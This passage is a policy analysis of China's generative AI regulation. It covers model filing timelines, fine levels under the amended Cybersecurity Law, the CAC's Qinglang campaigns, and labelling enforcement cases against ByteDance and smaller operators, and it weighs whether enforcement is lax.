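Qian estimates that review takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a product that uses an existing one. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the process and reduce companies' costs. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that the city's average had fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This fits Sheehan's account that the procedure became faster over time, but Sabio warns that processing times are still not guaranteed.

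Apple waited much longer. In March 2026 a software fault let some users in China turn on Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. Ma (2026) reported in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China* that Apple quickly fixed the fault and that the features remained unavailable "pending regulatory approval". On 15 July the CAC announced that services from Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia had completed filing.

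ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* says a lack of approval had kept Apple's AI features out of China for nearly two years. Filing may not account for the whole delay, since Apple also had to arrange to use Alibaba's and Baidu's technology. But Apple, one of the world's richest companies, did not launch the features in China without approval.

### Registration or licence?

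Scholars disagree about whether model filing amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that lawyers had observed that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, rather than obtain a licence. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan argued that regulators had brought registration closer to licensing by not accepting registrations until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

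Press coverage of the phone services shows the same uncertainty. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) calls the outcome "regulatory approval". MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) says the services had "been registered", but also that this removed a "key regulatory hurdle".

Sheehan's description fits model filing better, because officials test the product before launch and can keep it off the market. Zhang's fits algorithm filing and, to a lesser extent, application registration. Even model filing differs from an ordinary licence, though, because officials can keep asking for changes without ever refusing the filing, which may leave a company with no decision to challenge.

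Because officials can examine a model before its public release, they could add tests for weapons knowledge or deception without creating a new procedure. This matters because companies may build more dangerous systems in future. In 2024, however, all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected the tests to focus on content.

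## How the rules are enforced

Officials who catch a company breaking the AI rules usually start by summoning its legal representative or manager for a talk. They can also formally warn the company, publicly criticise it or order it to correct the problem. The heavier measures are fines, removal from app stores, and suspension or closure of the service. If officials suspect a crime, they pass the case to the police. They often combine several of these measures in a single case.

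### How large the fines are

The AI rules themselves provide for small fines or none. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company that fails to file its algorithm, or won't let users switch recommendations off, faces a warning, public criticism or a correction order, unless another law sets a penalty. If it still doesn't comply, or the case is serious, officials suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,300), according to the text on Digital Policy Alert. The 2023 measures on generative AI set no fine of their own. Article 21, in AGORA's translation, refers officials to the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. If those laws don't cover the breach, officials can warn the company, criticise it or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

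Larger fines therefore have to come from a statute, and the legislature raised the fines in the Cybersecurity Law from 1 January 2026. Under the old law, a company that neglected its security duties could be fined at most 100,000 yuan, or 1 million yuan if it ran critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The maximums are now 2 million yuan (about $286,000) and 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million), according to the Library of Congress' note on the amendment, *China* (2026). The ranges below come from the English translation by CSET, the Georgetown centre that also translated the filing standard.

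| Failing | Basic fine (yuan) | If the company refuses to correct it, or the case is more serious | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security at an ordinary company | 10,000–50,000 | 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million |
| Weak security at a critical infrastructure operator | 50,000–100,000 | 100,000–1 million | 2 million–10 million |
| Failure to stop or delete banned content | 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million | 2 million–10 million |

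Ordinary companies face the heaviest penalties for banned content. The basic fine is up to ten times as high as for weak security, and in the worst cases officials must also suspend or close the service or revoke a licence. App stores that knowingly carry software with banned content face the same penalties. Managers and other staff directly responsible can also be fined up to 1 million yuan each.

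None of the law's penalty articles mentions AI labels or the security assessment that a chatbot needs before launch. To fine a company under this law for an unlabelled AI picture, officials would have to treat the missing label as a breach of some broader duty. They must also reduce or waive a penalty where China's general law on administrative penalties provides for leniency. A state agency that neglects the security of its own network faces no fine under Article 72. Instead, a higher agency orders a correction and disciplines the staff responsible.

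### What the campaigns count

The largest numbers in news reports about Chinese AI enforcement come from the Qinglang ("Clear and Bright") campaigns, in which the CAC targets one named problem for a few months. The CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2025 and another in April 2026.

By June 2025 officials had acted on more than 3,500 AI products, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The CAC then turned to AI-generated rumours and vulgar content, and planned a technical monitoring system and more uniform penalties.

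The first phase of the 2026 campaign covered over 14,000 products and 6 million items of content, according to Merits & Tree, and reportedly 26,000 accounts. On 2 September the CAC published new totals of 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) doesn't specify which phase these cover. They are presumably for the second phase only, because a total for the whole campaign would include the more than 6 million items cleared in the first.

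The Chinese verb translated as "dealt with" in the first-phase figures, *chuzhi*, can cover anything from a correction order to a shutdown. English sources sometimes use a stronger word. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports the "removal" of over 14,000 products, and Tse used the same word for the 3,500 products of 2025. Neither total shows how many products were actually taken down. A product can also be very small, such as a mini-program that runs inside the messaging app WeChat, so 14,000 products does not mean 14,000 AI companies.

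The items are pieces of content rather than violations by AI developers. The 2026 campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that harms minors. The CAC's published examples included social media accounts that used face and voice swapping to pose as public figures, and sites whose AI characters had sexually explicit pictures or dialogue. An account holder who posts a fake video adds to the total even if the company behind the AI tool has followed every rule.

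The totals also don't show how much unlawful content officials missed. More than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips appeared in China in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The two 2026 totals add up to only about 11.6 million items, but most of the 2 billion clips may have been legal.

The September announcement describes large companies mainly as helpers. According to the CAC, the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and outputs and did more to comply with the labelling rules. The phone makers Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo rechecked apps already in their stores. Officials in Beijing told platforms to improve their detection of banned material, while those in Shanghai pushed platforms to audit themselves. Private companies therefore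 do much of the work of a campaign, and they have a reason to be strict because they are liable for the content they carry.

### Labelling cases

The CAC announced its first action against a group of apps less than three months after the labelling measures took effect. It summoned the apps' operators, set deadlines for corrections, and had apps removed from stores or shut down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *China* dates the decision to 25 November 2025 and lists warnings among the penalties. It also records that the CAC published further cases of AI content without the required labels on 12 February 2026. Merits & Tree describes the February action as a crackdown on unlabelled falsehoods, so it was partly about whether the content was true.

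On 28 April, the CAC announced that inspectors had found labelling failures in three products from a much bigger company, ByteDance: Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to virtual characters; and Jimeng, which generates images and video. Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that the CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law as well as of the generative AI and labelling rules. Local officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed what the CAC called strict penalties on the staff responsible.

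The CAC gave no details of those penalties, according to Reuters, and the reports mention neither a fine on ByteDance nor the removal of any of the three products. Xinhua's English report referred only to "three online platforms" without naming the company. Still, the regulator had publicly accused one of China's largest technology companies of breaking an AI rule that was eight months old, which is evidence against the belief that China leaves its leading AI companies alone.

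### The September notice

On 15 September 2026 the CAC published ten cases from its recent work on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Two of them concern AI services. The notice, which Xinhua reproduced in full, describes both companies without naming them.

A technology company in Sichuan ran a WeChat mini-program that offered AI chat and image generation. The company did not put visible or embedded labels on the output, even when users exported it, and had not carried out the required security assessment. The CAC cited the deep synthesis provisions, the labelling measures and older provisions on security assessments, and officials ordered the mini-program offline.

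A company in Jiangsu ran two websites as an "API relay station". Such a site sends users' questions to different companies' models through their programming interfaces and returns the answers, so customers can use many models in one place. The company had not done a security assessment. Officials gave it a warning and ordered it to correct this and deal strictly with the people responsible. The CAC did not report closing the websites. It also did not name the models, so it is unclear whether they included foreign models not filed in China.

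Officials fined neither AI company, but they fined six of the eight companies and institutions in the other cases. These included a hospital with 700 unfixed security flaws and a property company that had collected more than 5,000 customers' face data without their separate consent. Officials also referred one of the eight cases to the police because an employee had planted malicious code in a Beijing company's app before leaving.

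The law may partly explain this. The CAC cited only departmental rules against the two AI companies. In the other eight cases it cited at least one statute, such as the Cybersecurity Law or the Personal Information Protection Law, and statutes carry substantial fines. But the Sichuan company lost its product, which may well have cost it more than a 50,000 yuan fine would have.

The difference between the Sichuan and ByteDance cases is harder for the CAC to justify. Both companies broke the labelling rules, but the small Sichuan company's service went offline, while ByteDance kept all three of its products running, as far as the announcement shows. The breaches were not identical, since the CAC accused ByteDance of failing to label effectively, whereas the Sichuan company had no labels and no assessment. Even so, officials seem unlikely to shut down Jianying, which has a huge number of users,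 as readily as an obscure mini-program.

### Courts, police and ordinary law

Many Chinese cases involving AI could have been brought without any AI-specific rules. In February 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation published five cases of unfair competition in the AI industry, which National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) presents as examples to guide other companies. In one of them, a Shanghai company called Entropy Cloud had to pay a fine of about $9,000 for deceptive marketing of AI services (Digital Policy Alert, *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 62'692.7 fine*). It is one of the few AI cases with a published fine, and it rests on competition law, which applies to companies in any industry.

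The same goes for a copyright ruling by the Guangzhou Internet Court, listed by Merits & Tree in June 2026. The court held that an AI-generated illustration was not a protected work because the person claiming it had not given enough evidence of how they created it.

A Beijing court came closer to applying the AI rules in March 2026. An internet user had made AI-generated videos about a livestreaming host who had died. The videos falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol and had been pressured to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation. According to China Daily, the court held that people must check AI-generated content before publishing it, and noted that the user had broken existing regulations by failing to label the videos or cite sources. It ordered an apology and compensation. Although this was an ordinary reputation claim,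 the missing label counted against the user, so the labelling rules can matter in court even when no regulator has acted.

Police cases mostly concern rumours. In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of false claims about businesses, several of which involved AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man in Henan who made a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Another man, in Jiangsu, falsely claimed that a company's genuine driving video was made with AI, so his case did not involve the use of AI. Most of the people received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges. Counting all "AI cases" would therefore overstate how strictly China enforces its AI rules.

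### Is enforcement lax?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in 2024 that Chinese AI regulation was much friendlier to industry than it looked. In her view, the rules gave the public little protection and mainly signalled to companies that the government wanted the industry to grow. She thought this leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but might also leave regulators too slow to prevent accidents. CEPA's complaint about "spotty" enforcement also suggests that regulation is lenient.

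Zhang wrote before the labelling measures and both AI campaigns. Officials have since closed apps, sanctioned ByteDance and punished companies specifically for missing labels and assessments, so the claim that nobody enforces the rules is no longer tenable. They acted on four times as many products in the first phase of the 2026 campaign as in the opening months of the 2025 one. Some of that increase may reflect the growing number of AI products, since China had 602 million generative AI users by the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

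Her argument that the system favours industry has held up better. The heaviest published measures fall on small or unnamed operators, and large developers are seldom publicly fined. Even the maximum fine of 10 million yuan would mean little to a company like ByteDance. In September 2026 the CAC described the healthy development of AI applications as a goal alongside curbing misuse. Having both aims gives it an obvious reason to settle a matter with a leading company by summoning its managers rather than fining it.

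But a regulator can be lenient towards developers and still strict about content. The campaigns, the structure of the fines and most of the published cases show far more concern with what people see than with how companies build their models. Some of this enforcement protects ordinary people, for instance from impersonation, and some protects the Communist Party from criticism, but the totals do not separate the two. No developer in the cases described here was penalised for failing to test a model for dangerous abilities, which the binding rules do not require.

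Companies also face more pressure than the penalties suggest, because officials can require changes and delay a launch. Apple's long wait probably cost it far more than any fine under the Cybersecurity Law would have. But this control works best on companies that apply. The Sichuan and Jiangsu services both launched without the required assessment, and officials caught them only afterwards.

The number of cases regulators have missed is harder to establish, because nearly all the figures come from the CAC, which chooses the cases it publishes and benefits from large totals. An outside researcher could test part of the record by generating pictures with popular Chinese apps, checking the files for both kinds of label, and posting them to see which platforms add a notice. This would produce a compliance rate, which can't be calculated from the number of deleted posts.
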